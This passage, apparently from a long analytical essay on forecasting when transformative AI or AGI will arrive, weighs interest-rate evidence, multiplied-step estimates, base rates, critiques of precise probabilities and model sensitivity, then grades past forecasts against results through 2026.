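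How much this rules out depends on the probability in question. Suppose investors think that growth will either stay at 2% or jump to 30% ten years from now. With the same values as before, the real rate on a 30-year bond would be:

| Probability of the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

The rate rises slowly at first because the bond keeps its usual value in every future without a jump. At a 20% or 50% chance, the rate is almost the same if the jump is replaced with human extinction. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of transformative AI. But it's hardly possible to tell from rates whether investors see a 20% chance or none, since government borrowing or an aging population could easily move rates by the 0.7 points that a 20% chance would add.

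The argument also assumes that an extra dollar will be worth less in a richer world. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the goods people already have, an extra dollar loses value. But if AI leads to things that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that reverses aging, people may want to save more to afford them. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may also save more. Both kinds of saving would push interest rates down, so rates could be low even if many people expect transformative AI.

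Interest rates can reflect only what investors know about AI. If most investors underestimate AI and rates are too low, a few better-informed people could bet that bond prices will fall. They would profit once other investors agreed with them, even before transformative AI arrived. But to correct rates on their own, they would need enough money to move one of the world's largest markets, and they might have to wait a decade for others to agree. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centers push rates up whether or not the AI turns out to be transformative.

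Interest rates and growth figures also concern only economic effects, which may come years after AI becomes buildable.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster who doubts a plausible-sounding story can also break it into steps and multiply their probabilities, as Carlsmith did for the risk from AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* for AI that can learn nearly any human task, including physical ones, and costs less than $25 an hour to run. They gave a 60% chance to finding the necessary algorithms by 2043, 40% to training the AI fast enough, 16% to getting the running cost low enough and 46% to producing enough chips and electricity. Those four probabilities multiply to 1.8%. The remaining steps, which include avoiding political and social disruptions, lowered the result to 0.4%.

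The method makes forecasters consider obstacles they might otherwise skip, such as the supply of chips. But the product of the probabilities shrinks quickly even when no step looks unlikely. Five steps at 60% each give 7.8%, and ten give 0.6%.

Multiplying the steps' overall probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent, and steps toward AGI are not. Suppose AI is equally likely to be a fairly easy problem, where each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.3⁵, or about 30%. This is almost four times the 8% that comes from multiplying the five 60% chances together.

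Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this by estimating each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. Otherwise, their figure for chip production would have been much lower than 46%. Estimating this way is right but hard, because people struggle to imagine being surprised four times in a row and to revise their whole picture of AI accordingly. In the example, the five estimates should be 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, because each success makes it more likely that the problem is an easy one. A forecaster who starts at 60% but raises the later estimates only to 65%, 65%, 70% and 70% gets an overall probability of 12% instead of 30%.

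A commenter on the estimate also objected that a single chain leaves out alternative routes. Very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips, so the two don't both have to reach a fixed standard. AI that could do research but not physical work might also solve the remaining problems itself. The commenter compared the method to giving a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average, as if each of the five had to be above average, when the true chance is 1 in 2.

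Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that AI could greatly accelerate AI research, but they expected the need for real-world data to slow progress. A self-driving car can't learn everything in simulation, so companies have to send out fleets and collect data mile by mile. This is a fair reason to expect delays for AI that must drive, teach swimming and repair roofs, but it applies much less to AI that does only desk work. Their 0.4% estimate therefore shouldn't be compared directly with forecasts for that weaker milestone.

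The 16% for cost is also doubtful. According to the comment, it rests on an estimate that each signal between neurons is equivalent to 1 to 10 million FLOP, compared with 1 to 100 in Carlsmith's report on the brain. At that rate, GPT-3 should have had the abilities of an animal with about 1,000 neurons. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they did not believe this, and that AI already outperformed human brains at some tasks. But if artificial systems can do that with so little computation, a brain-based estimate of their running cost is probably far too high.

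### How much the base rate should count now

Davidson thought a starting estimate from the outside view was least useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is advancing, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. In 2021 he expected direct evidence to lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, because the best AI systems were still very limited. By 2026, for many kinds of work, the direct evidence supports a higher chance instead.

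The formula shows how strong that evidence has to be. With f = 1/300, the odds of AGI by 2036 start at 10 to 369, or about 1 to 37. To reach even odds, a forecaster needs evidence 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as it would be otherwise. Suppose she thinks that AI able to complete day-long software tasks had a 90% chance of existing by now if AGI is less than ten years away, and a 5% chance if it is further off. That evidence multiplies her odds by 18:

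| Chance of seeing such AI now if AGI is more than ten years away | AGI by 2036, f = 1/300 | AGI by 2036, f = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 52% |
| 20% | 11% | 21% |

Every cell depends on both the base rate and the reading of the evidence, and neither number comes from a measurement. The 20% row suits someone who thinks software is unusually easy to automate and AI could stay at this stage for decades. A forecaster who counts compute as trials must avoid counting its rapid growth again as fresh evidence.

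For a narrow milestone such as automating coding, measured progress should largely replace the base rate, because time horizons and uplift measure that ability. The base rate deserves more weight where such measurements don't exist. Nobody has a trend line for how AI will cope with all the cognitive work that programs can't score, or for how long researchers would need to find another approach if the present one stalled. On those questions, a forecaster in 2026 knows more than the person in isolation, but not enough to ignore 70 years in which progress was slower than enthusiasts hoped.

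## The view that no method supports a precise probability

Even a forecast from base rates includes numbers that someone had to choose, such as the probability that AI could already do day-long software tasks if AGI were still decades away. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't act on a probability that consists mostly of such choices. The essay is about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and only some of it applies to forecasts of dates.

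### What a number needs behind it

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must justify that probability to skeptics. A stranger's odds on a horse race need no such justification, because anyone can ignore them. They think there are only three ways to justify a probability.

One way to justify a probability is to count similar past events, known as a reference class. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past data they use, but that hardly matters to them. Another way is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can work out how often large ones happen, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. The last way is to point to a record of accurate forecasts,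 but this helps only if the skill carries over to the new question. For example, a record of predicting elections well would not be a reason to believe a forecaster who claimed, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasts of extinction from AI lack support because no past event is similar enough and nobody has a reliable theory of how technology and its governance will develop. Track records can't expose errors about very rare events either. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which one is better.

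That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another about the risk of extinction by 2100. The 75th-percentile estimate among the experts was still at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among the superforecasters. Averaging such estimates doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

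### From catastrophe to dates

The problem with rare events mostly doesn't apply to forecasts of dates, because the probabilities in dispute are rarely tiny. If events really happen 20% of the time, about 50 resolved questions are enough to show that a forecaster who keeps saying 40% is miscalibrated. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They call forecasting AI milestones "more achievable and meaningful" than forecasting extinction, and they count a good record on earlier milestones as evidence about later ones.

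Evidence about dates also arrives faster than evidence about extinction. The AI Futures Project revised its dates several times in 2026 in response to new measurements, while few participants in the tournament changed their minds about extinction.

The objection about theory applies more strongly to some methods than others. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumption that AGI needs about as much computation as a brain far more tenuous than any assumption in the asteroid model, which counts against Cotra's forecast. METR's time horizons are closer to the asteroid case, since METR measures many short tasks and forecasters extrapolate to long ones. But nobody can calculate how long a time horizon transformative AI would have, whereas physicists can calculate roughly how large a catastrophic asteroid is.

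Vague milestones are a separate problem for forecasting dates. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with this forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A stricter milestone would be more useful but harder to forecast, since few measured trends lead directly to it.

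How much support a date needs also depends on its use. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for less support when the policy imposes little burden, such as preparing for economic disruption, than when it restricts who may build or release AI. They also want forecasters to explain their process and evidence. By that standard, a published model is better than a survey average, which they think policymakers should ignore.

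### Forecasts in words

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they repeated that AI risk has no useful reference class and no precise model. In September 2026, they still included the 2024 essay in *At a glance* (AI as Normal Technology), a list of their most important essays.

*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, also gives a reason to care less about when AGI will arrive. It argues that AGI won't be a sudden break in what AI can do or how it affects the world, and that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have nothing new to act on.

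Some proponents of this view have made forecasts of their own. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) describes claims of rapid and widespread job losses as "unlikely to materialize". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that AI will affect the economy much as earlier technologies did "unless and until" something breaks the pattern. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, could do so. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it".

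In a later post, Narayanan predicted that even AI able to do every task in most cognitive jobs wouldn't cause a sudden change. He cited the precedent of software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers.

Narayanan and Kapoor use software engineering as a reference class, but it is only one case. They openly assume that AI resembles past technologies closely enough for the usual patterns to apply, unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. They may be right, but calling something "unlikely" is also a probability judgment, and theirs has no firmer basis than many of the numbers they reject. A reader of the 2024 essay raised a similar objection to its claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, since that is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk.

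The argument is more convincing as a rule that governments shouldn't impose costly restrictions because of a probability that reasonable people can reject. It doesn't show that all probabilities are equally bad.

### Twenty-one years from one parameter

Explicit models of AI progress have a similar problem. In a February 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa found that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model can move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value.

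A simplified calculation shows why past data help so little. Suppose the first doubling takes four months:

| Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% shorter | 11.4 months | 43 months |
| The same | 12 months | 60 months |
| 5% longer | 12.6 months | 86 months |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are only about five weeks apart, a gap that is easy to miss when the horizons are so uncertain. After fifteen, they are more than three and a half years apart. A forecaster has to choose between them long before there is enough data to distinguish them.

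Cotra's model allowed similar freedom. In an online discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo recalled going through her spreadsheet soon after its release and changing each input to a value that seemed more accurate to him. His median was around 2030, two decades earlier than Cotra's. Another participant asked why, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, Kokotajlo didn't admit that he had started with an intuition and then looked for parameters to fit it.

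Kokotajlo remembered the reverse, that the model had changed the intuition, but found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that a model is useful for expressing, refining and sometimes changing those intuitions.

Part of the disagreement behind the two dates was about facts people could later check. Once John Crox had measured the growth rates, a corrected version of Cotra's model gave about 2031, so the two dates don't show that the model was uninformative. But nobody could have known in 2020 which inputs were right.

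### Guesses and false precision

Critics of these models often make three complaints at once, each of which needs a different test: the inputs are guesses, the structure is a guess, and the results look more objective than they are.

Many inputs are guesses, including those in Kwa's smaller model. This matters only if other reasonable guesses would change the conclusion. In Kwa's model, a date after 2036 generally requires pessimistic values for the two most influential parameters at once. The conclusion changes more easily in the AI Futures Model when it relies on time horizons, because different values of a single disputed parameter give dates that span two decades.

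Kwa's model is steadier partly because it leaves out time horizons and starts from the share of AI research that AI has already automated. That share may be easier to estimate, but leaving out a disputed quantity doesn't by itself make the future more certain.

Guesses about a model's structure are harder to test, since trying different inputs can't reveal something missing from the model. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time it takes to retrain an AI after researchers find a better algorithm. Adding that time somewhat slowed the predicted progress after the Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues warned that there might be similar omissions they hadn't thought of.

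Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so any forecast that allows for this must include a guess. Brendan Halstead's does. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Someone would get the same figures by giving the model a 20% chance of being badly wrong and, in that case, giving the Automated Coder a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

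0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Halstead didn't describe the adjustment this way, and nothing in the data could show whether the chance of a bad model is 20% or 50%. At 50%, the first figure would be 45% instead of 60%.

False precision is a problem of presentation, and the easiest of the three to fix. Lifland and colleagues gave Eli Lifland's 90th percentile for the Automated Coder as October 2070, though nobody can justify a particular month 44 years away. After titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* models, Lifland agreed that readers could have mistaken the forecast for a simple extrapolation of data, because the write-up didn't prominently say how much it relied on chosen parameters. Lifland hesitated to add a disclaimer, worried that some people would then dismiss the forecast as useless. That is a real risk, but hiding the guesses would give critics a valid reason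 to object.

### In defense of imperfect models

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the *AI 2027* models as the least bad available and challenged critics to build better ones. One commenter replied that being the best available doesn't make a forecast good. The commenter argued that if small changes in chosen parameters can shift the result so much, the forecasters might as well have drawn the graph by hand.

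A hand-drawn graph would have given critics much less to examine, though. titotal could find the problems because the code was public, and Lifland and Kokotajlo offered a $500 reward for the mistakes. Nobody can check a forecast this way when a researcher simply says "2031". This is a good reason to publish a model, but publishing one makes a date more reliable only if somebody checks it and the forecasters respond.

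Numerical forecasts also make forecasters accountable, because others can grade them. *AI 2027* gave dates and figures that could be checked, while a forecaster who had written only that AI might advance quickly could claim success whatever happened. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, makes this point and presents probabilities as a complement to scenario planning and forecasts in words.

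A more basic reply is that people can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a ministry can spend $2 billion on preparations that will save $10 billion if AGI arrives before 2032 and nothing if it doesn't. The spending pays off on average only if the chance of AGI before 2032 is above 20%. A minister who gives no number still has to spend the money or keep it, and either choice makes sense only on some view of the odds.

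But this argument supports only rough probabilities. The ministry would make the same decision at 30% as at 80%, so it can act before the two forecasters settle their disagreement. Precision matters only near the probability at which the decision would change, and there a wrong choice makes little difference on average.

Forecasters can also acknowledge their ignorance by giving a wide range. Lifland's 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was June 2027 and the 90th was 43 years later, a range that is hard to call overconfident. But readers can't tell from a wide range whether the forecaster has strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence.

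*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to separate probability from ignorance. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen, you can be sure of a star on only one side in six, which Lohn calls Belief. As many as four sides might have a star, so its Plausibility is four in six. Based only on the sides you have seen, the probability is one in three. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance and shrinks as you see more sides.

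Applied to dates, this would distinguish a forecaster who knows a lot and gives AGI by 2035 a 25% chance from one who says 25% for lack of a better estimate. That distinction is useful, but it requires two uncertain numbers instead of one and makes experts' estimates harder to combine. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If they don't know how to assign the remaining probability, their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign it all to there being no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". A minister with a 20% threshold would still have to decide what to do when Belief is 17% and Plausibility is 67%.

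### Three routes to one date

When very different methods give the same date, that date probably doesn't depend on the quirks of any one method. This is why the AI Futures Project was somewhat encouraged in August 2026 that time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue had given it similar dates. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three gave "basically the same answer, independently".

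The revenue method works much like the others. So far, revenue at the leading AI company has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed the company's revenue when it first had an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used central estimates of five- to sevenfold a year.

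The three methods differ only in how they set one quantity in the AI Futures Model, the effective compute at which AI becomes an Automated Coder. They take everything else from that model, including future compute growth and how AI speeds up research. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that those shared parts are correct.

The forecasters also had a date in mind when they chose the inputs. Kokotajlo guessed the parameters before seeing the results. Lifland and colleagues said they had tried not to look at results while choosing but might have unconsciously favored their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs.

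The choice of thresholds left plenty of room for such a bias. With revenue growing sixfold a year, raising the revenue threshold tenfold delays the forecast date by about 15 months. Raising the time-horizon threshold tenfold delays it by about 13 months, since time horizons are doubling every four months. No measurement determines either threshold to within a factor of ten, so the forecasters could have unknowingly chosen thresholds that brought the dates closer together. The uplift method leaves less room for this because its threshold has a clearer meaning.

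The agreement is still some evidence for the forecast. If the revenue method had given 2040 and the uplift method 2028, the forecasters would have had to explain the difference, and their confidence should have fallen. But the agreement provides much less support than if three separate teams had reached the same date with their own models. If METR's later findings at Anthropic are right, the model's mistake was in a part that all three methods shared, so their agreement couldn't reveal it.

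Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and largely the same evidence, yet their August median forecasts for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart. When a reader noted that their forecasts for a later milestone weren't converging as the date approached, Lifland called the situation "somewhat concerning".

### Planning without probabilities

Planners can also choose several possible futures and prepare for each without saying how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues recommend this for AGI and compare it to military planning for a war over Taiwan, which goes ahead even if officials think such a war unlikely. They add that officials learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change the outcome. Forecasters would do better to ask how different policies would change the date of AGI.

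Narayanan and Kapoor favor measures that would help in any future, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which people can support without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. But they also support the open release of AI models, which they expect to make society more resilient if AI develops like earlier technologies, though they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously for now and being ready to change course. This advice makes sense only if uncontrollable AI is unlikely to appear before governments can react, so it depends on a judgment about timing.

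Formal rules for deciding without probabilities have a similar gap. One common rule is to choose the option whose worst-case regret is smallest. If the ministry spends its $2 billion and AGI doesn't arrive before 2032, its regret is $2 billion. If it waits and AGI does arrive, it loses $10 billion when it could have spent only $2 billion, so its regret is $8 billion. The rule therefore favors preparing, without requiring a probability estimate.

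The same rule would favor spending $2 billion to prevent $10 billion of damage from an alien invasion. No ministry does this, because none would include an alien invasion among its scenarios. Sarma and colleagues want scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", and an alien invasion fails only the first test. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for keeping governments' options open, likewise starts by assuming a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years. Both "plausible" and "real possibility" require some minimum probability, but neither paper states what it is.

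Choosing scenarios still requires judging how likely they are, but these judgments are easier to defend than a precise estimate. Planners only have to decide whether a future is likely enough to prepare for, and two people who put the probability of AGI by 2032 at 15% and 60% can agree that it is. Their disagreement matters again when money is short and preparing for one scenario means neglecting another.

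Planners also need a rough sense of the probabilities when they decide how long they can wait for a warning sign, such as AI completing the several-week software projects that Sarma and colleagues proposed. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI would go from two-week projects to year-long ones in about 17 months. If they double every seven months, it would take about 32. An agency that needs two years to respond could wait for the sign at the slower pace but would be too late at the faster one. The agency therefore needs some idea of which pace is more likely, though not the exact date of AGI.

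## How the forecasts have fared so far

Planners who need to know which pace of progress is more likely can check whose past forecasts were right. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2050 yet, but the dates some older forecasts gave for human-level AI have passed, and many recent forecasts of test scores, revenue and scientific results can now be compared with what happened.

### The older predictions

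Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts contradicted one another, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken, so it isn't evidence against surveying AI researchers. Katja Grace explained the mistake in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016). The data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column labeled "expert authority", which marked predictions that relied on expert opinion without further argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others had predictions in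 both groups. Sotala confirmed the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI 75 or more years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
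| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they seem to differ. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. The table doesn't show which group's dates are more accurate.

People who announce a date in public may also be unusually optimistic. The few who did so before 1980 were generally too early. But most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. AI researchers' reputation for predicting AI too early therefore comes partly from the few who announced dates publicly.

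### Forecasts made in 2022

In recent years, most forecasters have made the opposite error. The 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated the risk of extinction, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also included questions that resolved within a few years. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI did better than both groups expected on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school students:

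| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' excellent records elsewhere didn't help them here. Over all 38 questions, though, they were about as accurate as the experts.

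The participants overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 million and 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

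Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't outperform trend extrapolation. For forecasts a year or two ahead, this counts in favor of forecasters who extend measured trends.

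### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast AI's results for the end of 2025. They expected AI to advance unusually fast, and half of them thought HLMI would arrive by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
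| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

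The forecasts have a good record on benchmarks. Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result, and 70% to 87% of those ranges did, depending on the benchmark.

The FrontierMath forecast was less precise than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before that tended to guess too low, and those who answered afterwards guessed slightly too high, so the errors roughly canceled out.

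The revenue forecasts missed by the most, and only 58% of the ranges contained the result. The survey had given people an outdated starting figure. The three companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024, and it then grew 4.8-fold. Even someone who started from the correct figure and expected it to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

### The expert panel's forecasts

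The LEAP panel had less success with benchmarks. In November and December 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

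The forecast did miss, but the test was small. A reader of the institute's post noted that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The benchmark's problems also change over time. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025.

Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. Aigazine reports that only 23% of the experts expected AI to solve the benchmark by 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

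In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Most of the growth panelists expected by December had already happened.

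Todd had forecast 6 hours by the end of 2026. That may be about right. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, and if 80% horizons are still about five times shorter, that corresponds to 5.4 hours. (The comparison is rough, because METR had moved to harder tasks.)

The same panel's experts gave a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours, and its superforecasters gave 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which is five months at METR's latest pace, or ten months at the seven-month doubling time it measured in early 2025. The median expert therefore expected growth to become much slower than at any time since 2019.

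### The miss on mathematics

The largest error was in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, where AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, "like a Millennium problem" in Todd's summary. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. By late November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) had also listed the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI.

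The researchers had expected a wait of about 29 years, until 2054, but the wait was 21 months. The wording of the question can't explain much of this gap. The question gave a Millennium problem only as an example, so an easier unsolved problem might also have counted, which makes the forecast look even less accurate. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differently halved the expected wait, but halving this one would still give 2039.

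In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts a different question about the same achievement, namely how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). This was an easier test than a solution by AI alone, because substantial help from AI was enough. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts gave it 60% by 2040, and Aigazine gives their figure for 2030 as 20%. The experts disagreed strongly, with a quarter putting the chance by 2040 at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues.

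A result within about a year therefore surprised the panel, but much less than it surprised the researchers surveyed in 2024. Todd had given it only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

The strictest question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is still open. It requires an AI to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. Publication can take years, so someone could have foreseen the September proof and still given a date well after 2026. The word "independently" may also make the question hard to resolve, because mathematicians dispute who deserves credit for OpenAI's solution, as Live Science's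 *'Predatory behavior'* describes.

Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, even the most skeptical academic computer scientists would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems would be the time to panic. He objects to people who now dismiss the result and name some later achievement as the real test. His complaint is fair against anyone who once accepted the old test, but it doesn't settle how close AGI is, because proofs can be checked and AI has improved fastest at checkable work.

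### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

*AI 2027* was a scenario of unusually fast progress, so it could easily have been too early. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that overall, progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

The score depends on how one averages. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of predictions. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%, though they considered this a worse measure. The details were mixed:

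- The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, while in the scenario companies reached that value in June.
- Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph that the group had published, which contained an error.

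The scenario's written predictions did well. For example, it predicted that computer-using agents would appear in mid-2025 and struggle to find many users, which is what happened.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 90% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from about March 2027 to May 2028, and even at 70% it would run from October 2027 to March 2029. These dates assume a constant pace, but in November METR's findings at Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters' median dates were also later than the scenario's, so falling somewhat behind it doesn't show that their forecasts were too early.

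Company leaders' forecasts were also too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 well-known predictions and had settled five of them by August 2026. Only one came true, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. A third was the forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. By 2026 many software teams had AI write nearly all of their code, so Amodei was mainly wrong about the timing.

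The ledger's success rate of one in five is low partly because it collects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest. Todd's comparison is more favorable to the leaders. He thinks that things they expected in six months generally took six to 18. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics, in a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

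Todd chose which questions to compare and graded everyone's forecasts, including his own. He reports his failures, including the 7% for mathematics, but another author could have chosen questions that made the leaders look worse, such as the ones in the ledger. The finding that experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress on benchmarks is better supported, because the Forecasting Research Institute found the same in its own surveys.

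### From next year's scores to a date for AGI

Epoch AI compared participants in the AI Digest survey who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups did about equally well on the benchmark questions for 2025. The average score was −0.014 for the first group and 0.059 for the second, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39), so the 2025 results gave almost no reason to prefer either group's dates for HLMI.

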